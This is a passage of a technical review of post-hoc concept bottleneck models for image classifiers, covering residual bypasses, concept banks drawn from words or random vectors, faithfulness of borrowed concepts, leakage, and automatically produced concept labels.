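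| Target data | Original model | Concepts only | Concepts plus residual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| Bird species | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The figures for CIFAR and the birds are accuracies. The COCO-Stuff figure is mean average precision, which is high when images containing an object rank above the rest. For the two skin datasets, the figure is the chance that a random malignant lesion gets a higher score than a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5.

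HAM10000 is the best case for the method. A classifier using eight numbers per image did nearly as well as the full network, and its weights agree with dermatology. Blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks count towards malignancy, while typical networks and regular streaks count against it. CIFAR-100 is the worst case, with a drop of 18 points. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that the bank is too coarse to separate 100 classes. They describe the results on all the other datasets as comparable to the original model's, although the drop on CIFAR-10 was 11 points.

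The bird experiment took its concept examples from the bird dataset itself rather than from outside images, but it shows how much labelling the method saves. An ordinary concept bottleneck model on the same frozen backbone needed about 20 times as many concept labels to reach similar accuracy. With all the labels, the ordinary model was somewhat more accurate, at 0.629.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also write that their concept models "match the performance of the original model in HAM10000 and ISIC". This is hard to reconcile with the ISIC results, where the original model ranks a malignant lesion below a benign one 17.9% of the time and the concept model does so 26.4% of the time. The gap of 8.5 percentage points is seven times the standard error they report across ten training runs. The test set has only 100 malignant images, and the usual formula gives each rate a sampling error of about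 3 points, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger, but this uncertainty doesn't justify calling the results a match. The claim would fit the residual version better, though its standard error on ISIC was 5.6 points, so some runs must have done much worse than the average.

Both ISIC classifiers used the same frozen backbone, so the drop in performance comes from reducing its activations to eight scores. The eight signs may leave out something that matters, or the vectors fitted on Derm7pt may measure the signs poorly on ISIC images. Task accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations. The second is a question of faithfulness, which *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) addresses.

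### A path around the concepts

The last column of the table comes from a second version of the model. After training $g$ on the concept scores, Yuksekgonul and colleagues hold it fixed and train a residual predictor $r$, which receives the activations directly and adds its output to that of $g$:

$$\min_r\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(g(f_C(x)) + r(f(x)),\, y)\big]$$

The idea is that $r$ supplies whatever the bank lacks, and accuracy returns almost to the original level.

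The linearity of the combined model helps explain this recovery. The scores are a linear function of the activations, $g$ is a linear function of the scores, and $r$ is a linear function of the activations, so the sum of $g$ and $r$ is also linear in the activations. The residual predictor $r$ can cancel any part of $g$. With no penalty on the weights of $r$ and enough training, the sum would become an ordinary linear classifier on the activations, whichever concepts $g$ had used. Yuksekgonul and colleagues apply a small penalty, so some of $g$ probably remains, but the accuracy of the combined model is not evidence that the concepts are good.

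In the fabric example, the photograph's score from $g$ was 2.3 in favour of canvas. If $r$ adds −3, the total is −0.7 and the model rejects canvas, even though the list of concept weights still shows "striped" as strong evidence for it.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues checked how often this kind of reversal happens on the two CIFAR datasets. They found that the residual mostly changes answers when the concept classifier is unsure, and that the changes correct mistakes. However, adding the residual raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 0.520 to 0.680, so the models with and without it must disagree on at least 16% of the images, and the concepts don't account for the answers on those images. The residual also makes the model harder to repair. When they deleted a misleading concept and rescaled the remaining weights, accuracy rose by about 9 points without the residual and about 6 with it, since information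 about the deleted concept could remain in the residual.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a variant in which one layer receives the concept scores and the activations side by side. The order of training matters here because, if the layer learns from both at once, nothing in training makes it rely on the concepts first.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, proposed a direct measure of how much a model relies on such bypasses, which they call side channels. They replace the side channel's output with something that does not depend on the input and count how often the prediction stays the same. They class the residual post-hoc model as a side-channel model, but their experiments tested other models of this kind, on celebrity faces and sums of handwritten digits.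 Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, in some cases even when the concepts were enough for the task.

They then added a penalty for disagreement between the predictions with and without the side channel. In a linear model that predicts the label "young" for a face, the penalty moved most of the weight from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair and lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

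A linear classifier limits what the penalty can achieve, however good the concepts in the bank are. For example, no weighted sum of the scores for "striped" and "shiny" can express the rule that a fabric belongs to a class if it is striped or shiny but not both. A linear classifier therefore has to use a side channel or misclassify some fabrics. On the digit sums, the models with linear classifiers were accurate when they depended on the side channel and inaccurate when they did not.

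A large bypass can also make correcting a concept by hand useless. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained bird classifiers with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. Their model with a bypass of 20 numbers named 68% of species correctly, compared with 49% for a closely related model without a bypass. When they enlarged the bypass to 500 numbers and trained without special precautions, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones hardly changed the accuracy.

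Their remedy has two parts. They add a term to the loss that penalises wrong answers after all the concepts have been corrected, and they model the concepts and the bypass as varying together, so that correcting one shifts the other. For a single concept and a single bypass number, the shift is

$$\Delta r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c, r)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}\, \Delta c$$

With this training, correcting all 22 concepts raised accuracy above 90%. A linear classifier given only the 22 true concepts reached 85%, so the bypass added information while the concepts still influenced predictions. For transfer, the drawback is that this model learns from training images with concept labels, which the post-hoc design was meant to avoid.

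Removing the bypass altogether can reduce performance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that removing it from a concept-based language model lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, from 0.36 to 0.31. The model's developers kept the bypass.

### Concepts given as words

Learning concepts from pictures requires labelled pictures, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried taking the concepts from words instead, using CLIP as both the backbone and the source of the concept vectors. They looked up each class name in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday relations, and collected what the thing has, is, is part of or is made of. For a cat, this gives phrases such as "whiskers" and "sharp claws". CLIP's text encoder turned each phrase into a vector, and the rest of the procedure stayed the same.

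Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.520 with concepts from the Broden pictures to 0.600 with concepts from words, closing a little under half of the gap to the original model. CIFAR-10 rose from 0.777 to 0.833 and COCO-Stuff from 0.741 to 0.755. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the words themselves. The bank for CIFAR-100 also grew from 170 concepts to 527, and a larger set of scores carries more information about the activations, whatever the concepts are called. Some of the phrases also nearly name the class. For a dog, ConceptNet's "is a" relation supplies "canine".

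CLIP's weakness on specialist terms limits the method, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported results for concepts learned from words only on the everyday images. They hoped that CLIP-like medical models would handle the specialist terms, but in 2022 these models had much less training data than CLIP.

Words need no labelled images, but they still need a backbone that shares a space with a text encoder. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, extended the idea to ordinary image networks. While their network learns the task, an extra loss pulls its features for each image towards CLIP's average for that image's class. The text vectors $t_i$ then refer to directions in the new network too, and a user can choose the words after training. A program writes the weight vector $v_c$ of each class as

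$$v_c = \sum_i \alpha_{ci}\, t_i + R_c$$

where $\alpha_{ci}$ is the importance of word $i$ for class $c$, and $R_c$ is the part that the chosen words leave over.

In the post-hoc model, this remainder would bypass the named concepts. Tan and colleagues instead use it to look for missing concepts. Their program searches a larger vocabulary for the word whose vector is closest to $R_c$, subtracts that word's contribution, and repeats until little is left. The search always returns the closest word, even if it doesn't fit. Aligning each image with its class average may also wrongly pull a plain sample of a usually striped fabric towards "striped".

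### When the names make no difference

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained linear concept models on photographs of 100 kinds of object, using random strings such as "yeoxs" and "mdacdbud" as the concepts. Accuracy was above 85%, and it was about the same when the concepts were terms from Roman law.

The reason is the same one that let the residual predictor undo $g$. If one linear layer $W_c$ computes the concept scores and another, $W_f$, computes the classes, then

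$$W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x)$$

for a single matrix $W$, and the concepts drop out of the calculation. The two-dimensional example shows how little the names matter. Its two scores determine both activations exactly, so a classifier that receives the scores can do anything a linear classifier on the activations could. Renaming "striped" and "shiny" as "yeoxs" and "mdacdbud" would change nothing.

A post-hoc model's accuracy is evidence about its concepts when the concept bank is small compared with the number of activations, because the concept scores then lose information. The low accuracy on CIFAR-100 suggests that the bottleneck did restrict the information reaching the classifier. A larger bank restricts it less, so accuracy becomes weaker evidence about the concepts.

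Using a small concept bank doesn't prove that the concepts are relevant either. The HAM10000 network had already learned to separate malignant from benign lesions, so its activations probably differ strongly between the two, and even badly fitted vectors could capture that difference. This may partly explain why the same eight signs did so much worse on ISIC, which the network had not been trained on. Testing eight random vectors would be a useful control.

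Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step inside the layer that computes the concept scores, so that the two layers no longer merge. They also train the classifier to imitate a linear classifier on the same backbone, which recovers some of the lost accuracy. Accuracy was 85.5% with relevant concepts and about 60% with random strings, compared with 91.3% for the linear classifier. Accuracy therefore depends on the concept bank, but even random strings gave a result far above the 1% expected from guessing.

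### Choosing the concepts

Tapli and colleagues also suggest a way to judge a bank before training anything. A vision-language model, meaning one that like CLIP relates images to text, scores every concept against an image. They keep the 100 highest scores, convert them into shares $p_j$ that sum to 1, and compute the entropy

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

If a few concepts stand out, the entropy is low. If all 100 score alike, it reaches its maximum of about 4.61.

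On the 100 kinds of object, the average was 3.66 for concepts that a language model had written for the classes, 4.50 for concepts from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. An even spread over 39 concepts would give 3.66, and one over about 90 would give 4.50. The gap was smaller on the bird photographs, where human-annotated attributes scored 4.31 and Roman law concepts 4.49, even though the attributes are far more relevant. Birds share most of their attributes, so a good description of one may have no concept that stands out. The measure favors selective scores, which is not quite the same as favoring relevant concepts, and its values are comparable only within one vision-language model.

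Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, look for concepts the backbone already encodes by training a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image activations. Language models name the features and discard names that are not visual or not useful for the task. The method then selects concepts one at a time, each time adding the one that most improves the reconstruction of the image activations from the concepts' text vectors. It approximates each image's activations with a combination of a few text vectors, discards the remainder, and trains a linear classifier on the reconstruction.

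Average accuracy across 11 datasets was 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the original activations. In tests on three of the datasets, accuracy nearly levelled off at 300 concepts. It fell when the concepts came from a different backbone, which suggests that a list of words tuned to one network doesn't transfer fully to another, even though any text encoder can process it. The gap was wider on skin lesions, at 81.4% compared with 83.2%. Gong and colleagues suspect that general-purpose models can't describe lesions in the right terms.

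The design rewards good reconstruction, and a classifier that receives a close copy of the activations will be accurate even if the concepts are misnamed. For example, when the classifier correctly identified a Tibetan terrier, one of the top concepts was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes".

### One large bank for many tasks

In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) built a bank of 989 concepts to cover microscope images of tissue in general, whereas the eight skin signs suited one medical question. They extracted noun phrases from the captions of Quilt-1M, a collection of about a million image-caption pairs, merged variants of the same term and kept the most frequent terms. A language model removed diagnoses, which would have given away the answer, so the bank contains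 "signet ring cell" but not "carcinoma". They used the bank unchanged for seven classification tasks in six organs.

A tissue slide is too large to process at once. Their classifier cuts it into tiles, about 12,000 for an average slide, and takes a weighted average of the tiles' activations. Lazard and colleagues then explain the average, $z$, by finding non-negative amounts $u$ of the concept vectors $C$ that rebuild it:

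$$\min_{u \ge 0}\ \lVert C u - z \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \lVert u \rVert_1$$

The second term keeps the list to around 25 concepts. Unlike the post-hoc formula, this one makes each concept's score depend on the others. With λ close to zero, it gives the fabric photograph 1.4 for "striped" and 0 for "shiny", so "shiny" no longer gets a false score.

The difference matters a great deal with 989 overlapping concepts. To measure it, a language model turned the concept scores into a short description of each class, and a language-model judge compared this description with one that a pathologist had approved. The judge gave an F1 score from 0 to 1, which is high only if the description includes most of the expected features and few others. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with a pathologist's.

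| How the concepts get their scores | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random concepts | 0.09 |
| Separate similarity score for each concept, on each tile | 0.11 |
| The same, keeping the top 25 | 0.31 |
| Sparse combination, on each tile | 0.47 |
| Sparse combination, on the slide average | 0.50 |

Scoring each concept separately, much as the 2022 method does, was no better than picking concepts at random. The slide average gave about the same quality as the tile-by-tile version and took 5.5 milliseconds per slide instead of about a minute.

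Lazard and colleagues also tried predicting from the concepts alone, without the remainder. On the ranking measure used for the skin lesions, this averaged 0.93, compared with 0.96 for the strongest opaque model, though the decision thresholds needed resetting. They argue that this challenges the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their case is weaker than it sounds, because their bank has 989 vectors for 768 activations, more than enough to describe nearly anything, and the descriptions that come with the classifier score only 0.50.

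A version of the bank with 97 concepts did worse, and a larger one with 3,346 did no better. Adding the specific features that the bank lacked for each class raised F1 by 5 points on average and by 22 for one liver cancer. So gaps in coverage limited the bank, and its coverage depends on what people happen to mention in captions.

Concept banks learned without text avoid that limit, but their concepts have no names. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) learns 1,024 visual parts from a frozen image backbone, without labels or text, and describes each image with at most 16 of them. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 83.2%, compared with 83.4% for the backbone. However, it trains a separate bank for each dataset.

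In one of two transfer tests, Lazard and colleagues applied classifiers trained on a large public cancer collection, with the same bank, to slides from another collection. For the two types of lung cancer, the descriptions were as good as before or better, with F1 scores of 0.52 and 0.58. F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.31 for a breast cancer subtype and from 0.43 to 0.27 for a colorectal one. The new breast and colon sets were much smaller than the lung set and may not have contained all the features listed in the reference descriptions.

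In the other, they kept the words and changed the vision-language model. All three models they tried classified well, with average scores above 0.86, but F1 was 0.50 for one and only 0.27 and 0.22 for the others. Even the model with the highest F1 had almost identical vectors for "clear nucleus" and "corps rond", a kind of abnormal skin cell, so no scoring method could reliably tell the two apart.

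## Testing whether a borrowed concept still means the same thing

Task accuracy could not show why the eight borrowed clinical signs did so much worse on one set of skin images than on another. Finding out requires testing the concept scores themselves. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues define what such a test should measure and run it on images whose true concepts they know.

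### What makes a concept faithful

Let $\pi$ be the layer that turns the backbone's activations $f(x)$ into concept scores, and let $c$ be the concepts truly present in image $x$. Schmalwasser and colleagues call $\pi$ faithful if its weights $\theta$ give the lowest expected error on the target data:

$$\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim P_{\text{target}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi_{\theta'}(f(x)),\, c)\big]$$

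The average includes only target images, so a "striped" detector that never fails on zebras still scores poorly if it fails on fabrics. The formula does not use the image's final label.

A detector is faithful under this definition if it is the best available, but the best available may be poor. If the backbone discards colour, no layer on top of it can recover "red". The detector with the lowest error then gives every image the same score, the overall share of red images, so it is faithful by the formula but useless. This is a practical problem, since Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that the standard bird attributes were on average much harder to learn than the bird species. An engineer therefore needs to know how large the error is as well as whether different weights could reduce it.

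*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) uses "faithful" differently, to describe an explanation that represents the model's internal computation. Suppose a score named "striped" responds to fur rather than stripes, and the model relies on that score. The explanation "it used the striped score" is faithful by that definition, even though the concept is unfaithful in the sense used here.

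### Why meaningless scores can classify well

In experiments by Tapli and colleagues, random words made a surprisingly good concept bank. Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced each concept vector with random numbers. A classifier can still do well with these vectors, because the original activations can be recovered from the scores if there are enough random vectors.

Take a backbone with three activations, where the third always equals the sum of the other two. A photograph has activations (3, 1, 4). Two random concept vectors, (0.5, −1, 2) and (1, 1, −0.5), give it these scores:

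$$0.5 \times 3 - 1 \times 1 + 2 \times 4 = 8.5 \qquad 1 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 4 = 2$$

The activations have the form $(z_1, z_2, z_1 + z_2)$, so the two scores give the equations $2.5z_1 + z_2 = 8.5$ and $0.5z_1 + 0.5z_2 = 2$. The only solution is $z_1 = 3$ and $z_2 = 1$. The two scores are meaningless, but they still determine all three activations because only two of the activations can vary freely.

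The general version works the same way. Suppose the $d$ activations depend linearly on $m$ underlying quantities $z$, so that $f(x) = Uz$. A random matrix $P$ with at least $m$ rows produces the scores $c = PUz$, and

$$f(x) = U(PU)^{+}c$$

where $^{+}$ marks the pseudo-inverse, the matrix that solves such a set of equations. If $W$ is the original network's last layer, a new classifier with the weights $WU(PU)^{+}$ reproduces every one of its predictions. The number of random concepts this takes depends on $m$, which may be far smaller than $d$.

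Real activations probably lie near a curved surface rather than a flat one. For this case, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that projecting points onto enough random directions approximately preserves the distances between them. The number of directions needed grows in proportion to $m$ but only with the logarithm of $d$. Strongly curved surfaces need more directions, and the classifier may have to be non-linear to undo the projection.

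They tested the idea on the two CIFAR datasets, the bird photographs and a set of synthetic shapes, training only a sparse linear classifier on fixed random vectors. As they added vectors, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck, and a linear decoder rebuilt the activations with less error. Concept banks made from labelled pictures, from ConceptNet phrases or by a language model did only slightly better than random banks of the same size.

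This gives a baseline that takes very little compute, though it doesn't prove that the named concepts were wrong, since a bank of perfect detectors might have scored no higher. If a bank of 170 named concepts reaches 52% on some task, the right comparison is the score of 170 random vectors, and only the difference can count as evidence for the names.

### A test with known concepts

The synthetic shapes come from the Elements dataset. Every object in it has a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square, so the true concepts are known. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a small backbone to identify objects in images that contain several of them. Their target task was to classify images of a single object into 36 classes.

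They then fitted concept vectors from four sets of examples that shared one definition of the concept and differed only in their pictures: single-object images like those in the target task, images of several objects that all have the concept, images in which at least one object has it, and images that look nothing like the target images, such as abstract patterns.

Two classifiers used the resulting scores. One was a trained linear classifier, and the other was a fixed rule that assigns the correct class to each combination of true concepts. For example, it assigns "red", "striped" and "square" to the class "red striped square". The rule cannot adjust to scores that no longer match the concepts they are named after.

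| Examples used to learn the concepts | Concept accuracy on those examples | Concept accuracy on the target | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects, as in the target | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Visually distinct pictures | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

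In the last row, the concepts are 98% accurate on the source data and the finished model is 100% accurate, but the fixed rule gets only 21%. The trained classifier had learned to use scores that no longer matched their names, and an engineer who checked only the first two figures would have missed this.

The 0.77 for concepts learned from the visually distinct pictures is also barely better than the score detectors would get by always answering "absent". Each target image has exactly one shape, one colour and one texture. To form 36 combinations, the three attributes need at least ten values between them (three, three and four). At least 70% of the concepts are therefore absent from any image, and detectors that always answered "absent" would be right at least that often.

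In the row for objects that all share the concept, concept accuracy is only 0.70 while the fixed-rule score is 0.99, probably because the vectors point the right way but the cut-off between "present" and "absent" is in the wrong place. Their cosine similarity to vectors fitted on the target data averaged 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. A picture with five striped objects probably activates "striped" more strongly than a picture with one. If the cut-off suits five objects, the detector would mark every concept "absent" in pictures with one object, which gives roughly the observed 70% accuracy. The scores can still rank the colours, shapes and textures correctly, and a rule that picks the highest score for each attribute would then succeed.

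An engineer could repair such a bank by moving the cut-offs, which takes a few labelled target images per concept. The vectors from the visually distinct pictures had a similarity of only 0.47, and moving the cut-offs would not fix them. Concept accuracy alone would have wrongly ranked the repairable bank below the other, at 0.70 against 0.77.

Most real tasks have no fixed rule to apply, because nobody can write down which weights on 170 concepts make something a deckchair. The obvious substitute is to label some target images for the concept itself. With 100 images, an accuracy near 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is small enough to distinguish it from 0.98. Half of the images should contain the concept, so that a detector that never fires scores only 0.5. The number of labels grows with the size of the bank, and 100 labels for each of 170 concepts is 17,000 labels.

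### Leakage is a separate fault

A concept score can be accurate and still carry information unrelated to the concept. Suppose every striped fabric scores above 0.5 for "striped", but deckchair canvas scores about 0.9 and shirting about 0.7. Both are correctly identified as striped, yet the classifier can use the exact scores to separate canvas from shirting, even though the difference has nothing to do with how striped either fabric is. Researchers call this information leakage. It was an early complaint about concept bottleneck models, and it probably affected the x-ray model whose grades got slightly worse when it received the true clinical signs. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found that the models struggled to meet all three goals of the design, which were that people could interpret them, predict them and intervene on them.

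Leakage depends on how the classifier uses the concept scores, while faithfulness depends only on the scores themselves. On Elements, the most faithful concepts, which were learned from the target data, had the highest leakage. With them, the trained classifier scored 0.56 on one published leakage measure, where 0 means no leakage, compared with 0.41 for concepts learned from the visually distinct pictures. The fixed rule has zero leakage by definition, even when the concepts it receives are wrong. A low leakage score is therefore not evidence that a borrowed concept has kept its meaning.

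Both faults differ from a reasoning shortcut, in which a model trained on labels and rules learns concepts with unintended meanings. A model can have all three problems at once.

### Estimating the damage without concept labels

An engineer with no concept labels for the fabrics cannot measure the error there, but can estimate how far it might exceed the error on the source data. For this Schmalwasser and colleagues borrow a bound from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one kind of data and used on another:

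$$J_{\text{target}} \le J_{\text{source}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d + \Omega + \lambda$$

The engineer wants to know $J_{\text{target}}$, the detector's average absolute error on the target data. $J_{\text{source}}$ is the same quantity on the source data, which has labels.

The divergence $\hat d$ measures how much the source and target activations differ for the kind of detector in use. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of such detectors, between how often the pair disagrees on the source and how often it disagrees on the target, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Disagreements matter because one of the two detectors could be the correct one. If no pair disagrees more often on fabrics than on animals, a detector that nearly always agrees with the correct one on animals must also do so on fabrics.

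$\Omega$ accounts for chance variation in the sample. It shrinks as the number of images grows and rises with the flexibility of the detectors. $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single detector can reach on the two datasets.

Nobody can search through all pairs of detectors, so the practical estimate comes from training a classifier to tell source activations from target activations. If it gets a share $e$ of held-out images wrong, then

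$$\hat d \approx 2(1 - 2e)$$

At $e = 0.5$ the classifier does no better than chance, so $\hat d = 2(1 - 1) = 0$ and the change of dataset adds nothing to the bound. At $e = 0.05$ it correctly identifies which dataset nearly every image came from, so $\hat d = 2(1 - 0.1) = 1.8$, and half of that adds 0.9 to the bound. A detector with an error of 0.02 on the source could then have an error of up to 0.92 on the target, before counting $\Omega$ and $\lambda$. Since the error on a yes-or-no concept cannot exceed 1, this bound rules out almost nothing. Even $e = 0.25$ adds 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss.

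The bound therefore fails as a guarantee in the cases that worry people, but it may still help in choosing between several source datasets. Across pairs of the four Elements datasets, the estimated divergence correlated above 0.9 with the change in concept error from source to target. For the bird photographs and Broden, the correlation was above 0.85 after matching attributes such as "bill" to "beak".

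Part of this agreement may come from how the team set up the bird test. For each concept, they took the positive examples from the source dataset and the negative examples from the target. A detector can separate those examples by learning to tell Broden photographs from bird photographs, without learning anything about beaks, and it will then find no beaks among the birds. This shortcut gets easier to learn as the datasets diverge, so divergence and error would rise together even if beaks looked the same in both. An engineer who takes both positive and negative examples from the source avoids this problem, but the reported correlation may then be stronger than the one they would find.

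This analysis assumes covariate shift, so the estimate can miss a change in the concept's definition. Two clinics might use the same camera on similar patients, but one might call streaks "irregular" far more readily. A classifier could not tell their images apart, so $e$ would be 0.5 and the estimated divergence zero, although the labels disagree. The disagreement would be included in $\lambda$, which Schmalwasser and colleagues treat as negligible.

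$\lambda$ can be large even when both datasets define the concept the same way. It is small only if one linear detector is accurate on both, and a backbone might represent a zebra's stripes and a deckchair's in directions too different for a single detector to capture. The divergence estimate can also overstate the problem. If every fabric was photographed on a white table, the classifier will use the table to distinguish the datasets, and the estimated divergence will be large whether or not the table affects the detection of "striped".

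### When another model supplies the labels

Learning the concepts on the target images removes the shift, but it requires concept labels for those images. Several methods use a model to produce them. In a label-free concept bottleneck model, a language model lists concepts that might matter for the task, CLIP scores every target image against every concept phrase, and a layer on the backbone learns to reproduce those scores. VLG-CBM uses Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts any phrase and draws boxes around the regions it predicts match. A concept counts as present if the confidence of at least one of its boxes exceeds a threshold. A third approach asks a vision-language model "Is this concept present?" and uses the probability of "yes" as the label.

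These labels contain mistakes, and the harm these mistakes do depends on whether they are random or systematic. Suppose a labeller gets a random 25% of the fabrics wrong, so that 75% of the striped fabrics and 25% of the plain ones are labelled "striped". The detector cannot predict which labels are wrong, so it learns to score striped fabrics at about 0.75 and plain ones at about 0.25, and a cut-off at 0.5 still separates them perfectly. Suppose instead that the labeller calls every checked fabric striped. Checks can be detected from the activations, so the detector learns to give checked fabrics high scores, and training on more images labelled this way reinforces the error.

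Schmalwasser and colleagues derive the general condition for a linear layer with a standard loss. Let $\tilde c(x)$ be the automatic label and $c(x)$ the true one. When training on the automatic labels has finished, the detector's prediction minus $\tilde c(x)$, multiplied by any one activation, averages to zero over the images, since otherwise a further change of the weights would reduce the loss. The prediction minus the truth equals the prediction minus $\tilde c(x)$, plus $\tilde c(x)$ minus the truth. The part that involves the prediction drops out of the average, so the remaining slope of the true loss is proportional to

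$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x) - c(x))\, f_j(x)\big]$$

for each activation $f_j$. If this is zero for all of them, the detector is as good as one trained on true labels. That happens when the labels are correct, or when their errors have no relation to anything in the activations.

Strictly, random flips don't meet the condition. A flip can only lower the label of a striped fabric and raise that of a plain one, so the errors are correlated with stripes. This moves the scores from 0 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.75. The yes-or-no answers stay the same, but the scores are misleading if read as probabilities. Schmalwasser and colleagues report almost no correlation between random flips and the activations, which is surprising unless they looked only at whether a label was wrong and ignored the direction of the error.

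They tried several labellers on Elements, with DINOv3, another pretrained image model, as an alternative to CLIP:

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the target | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The random errors did almost no harm, as predicted. With labels from Grounding DINO, the concepts were right 85% of the time, but the fixed rule hardly beat guessing, which would give 0.03. Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but mostly failed to find the other concepts. Concept accuracy was still high because "absent" is usually the correct answer for a single concept, but the rule needs the correct shape, colour and texture together.

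Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose ranking labellers by the average correlation between their errors and the backbone's activations, where lower is better. Grounding DINO scores 0.142, CLIP 0.152 and DINOv3 0.155, so they prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion. The fixed rule ranks the three in the opposite order.

A correlation ignores the size of the errors. A labeller that is wrong on three images in a thousand can have the same correlation as one that is wrong on three hundred. Schmalwasser and colleagues say that a concept becomes unfaithful when the errors are both large and correlated, but the ranking uses only the correlation.

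Averaging over single activations can also hide systematic errors. A labeller that never reports stripes is wrong on exactly the striped images, so its errors correlate with each activation only as strongly as stripes do. If the backbone spreads "striped" over many activations, each of these correlations is small, even though the labeller misses every striped image. Around 50 activations that are uncorrelated with one another, each with a correlation of 0.14 with the errors, would together be enough to predict the errors perfectly. The difference between 0.142 and 0.155 is therefore very little help in choosing a labeller.

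The correlation also has a practical drawback, because calculating it requires the true concept labels. Anyone who has those labels for a sample of target images can use them to test the trained concepts directly, which avoids the labeller's errors.

The angle between vectors would not have been a better guide here. The vectors fitted on labels from the three automatic labellers had cosine similarities of between 0.02 and 0.05 to those fitted on true labels. The similarity was also 0.02 for vectors fitted on labels with random errors, even though their concepts were 98% accurate. With many activations, many directions can separate the same images, so a vector far from the reference direction may still be a good detector.

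Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's failure to the test images, which show coloured shapes on a white background and are unlike the photographs that these labellers learned from. It would probably do better on fabrics. But for the first 50 bird attributes, the errors of all three labellers also correlated significantly with the activations, so systematic mistakes are not confined to artificial images. It is unclear how much those mistakes damage the bird concepts, because the study had no equivalent of the fixed rule to test them with.

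### The choice of example pictures

Human labels don't settle a concept's meaning either, because the meaning they give it depends on which pictures people labelled. Ramaswamy and colleagues used Bau and colleagues' method to name the units of one scene-recognition network twice, once with the annotated photographs in ADE20k and once with those in Pascal. Of the 123 units that passed the threshold with both collections, 69 got radically different names. One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "airplane" with Pascal, and another changed from "cradle" to "cat".

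Units with two meanings could explain this, so they checked how many of the 69 responded strongly to both of their names, and found only seven. The check is less decisive because the collections don't share a vocabulary. ADE20k's labels include "autobus", and every unit named "bus" using Pascal and something unrelated using ADE20k scored 0.0 for "bus" in ADE20k. Some of these units may well respond to buses in both collections. The new name would then be less alarming as a fact about the network, but just as much of a problem for someone who stores the unit under its first name.

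For the 32 most common concepts, the concept vectors learned from Pascal and ADE20k were also not very similar, although each predicted its concept well in the dataset it came from. The same label often covered different kinds of images. In Pascal, images labelled "bedroom" tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed with little of the room in view, while ADE20k shows whole bedrooms. A "bedroom" vector learned from Pascal may therefore partly represent sleeping people and animals.

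One suggested check needs no concept labels. An engineer runs the original network on the example pictures, resets its last layer, and retrains that layer on those pictures to imitate the network's own predictions. A perfect set of pictures would allow perfect imitation. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. For a bird model with pictures of the same kind as its training data, the figure was 89.3%. The retrained layer has access to every activation, so an explanation limited to the labelled concepts is unlikely to do better. This ceiling measures how well the pictures cover what the network has learned, and a high value wouldn't show that any particular concept name is right.

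A bank can also be missing a concept that changes how the others relate. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles, expecting one to grow as the other shrinks. Diving into the ocean shortens both distances, and the two concepts make no sense together until the traveller adds the concept of depth.

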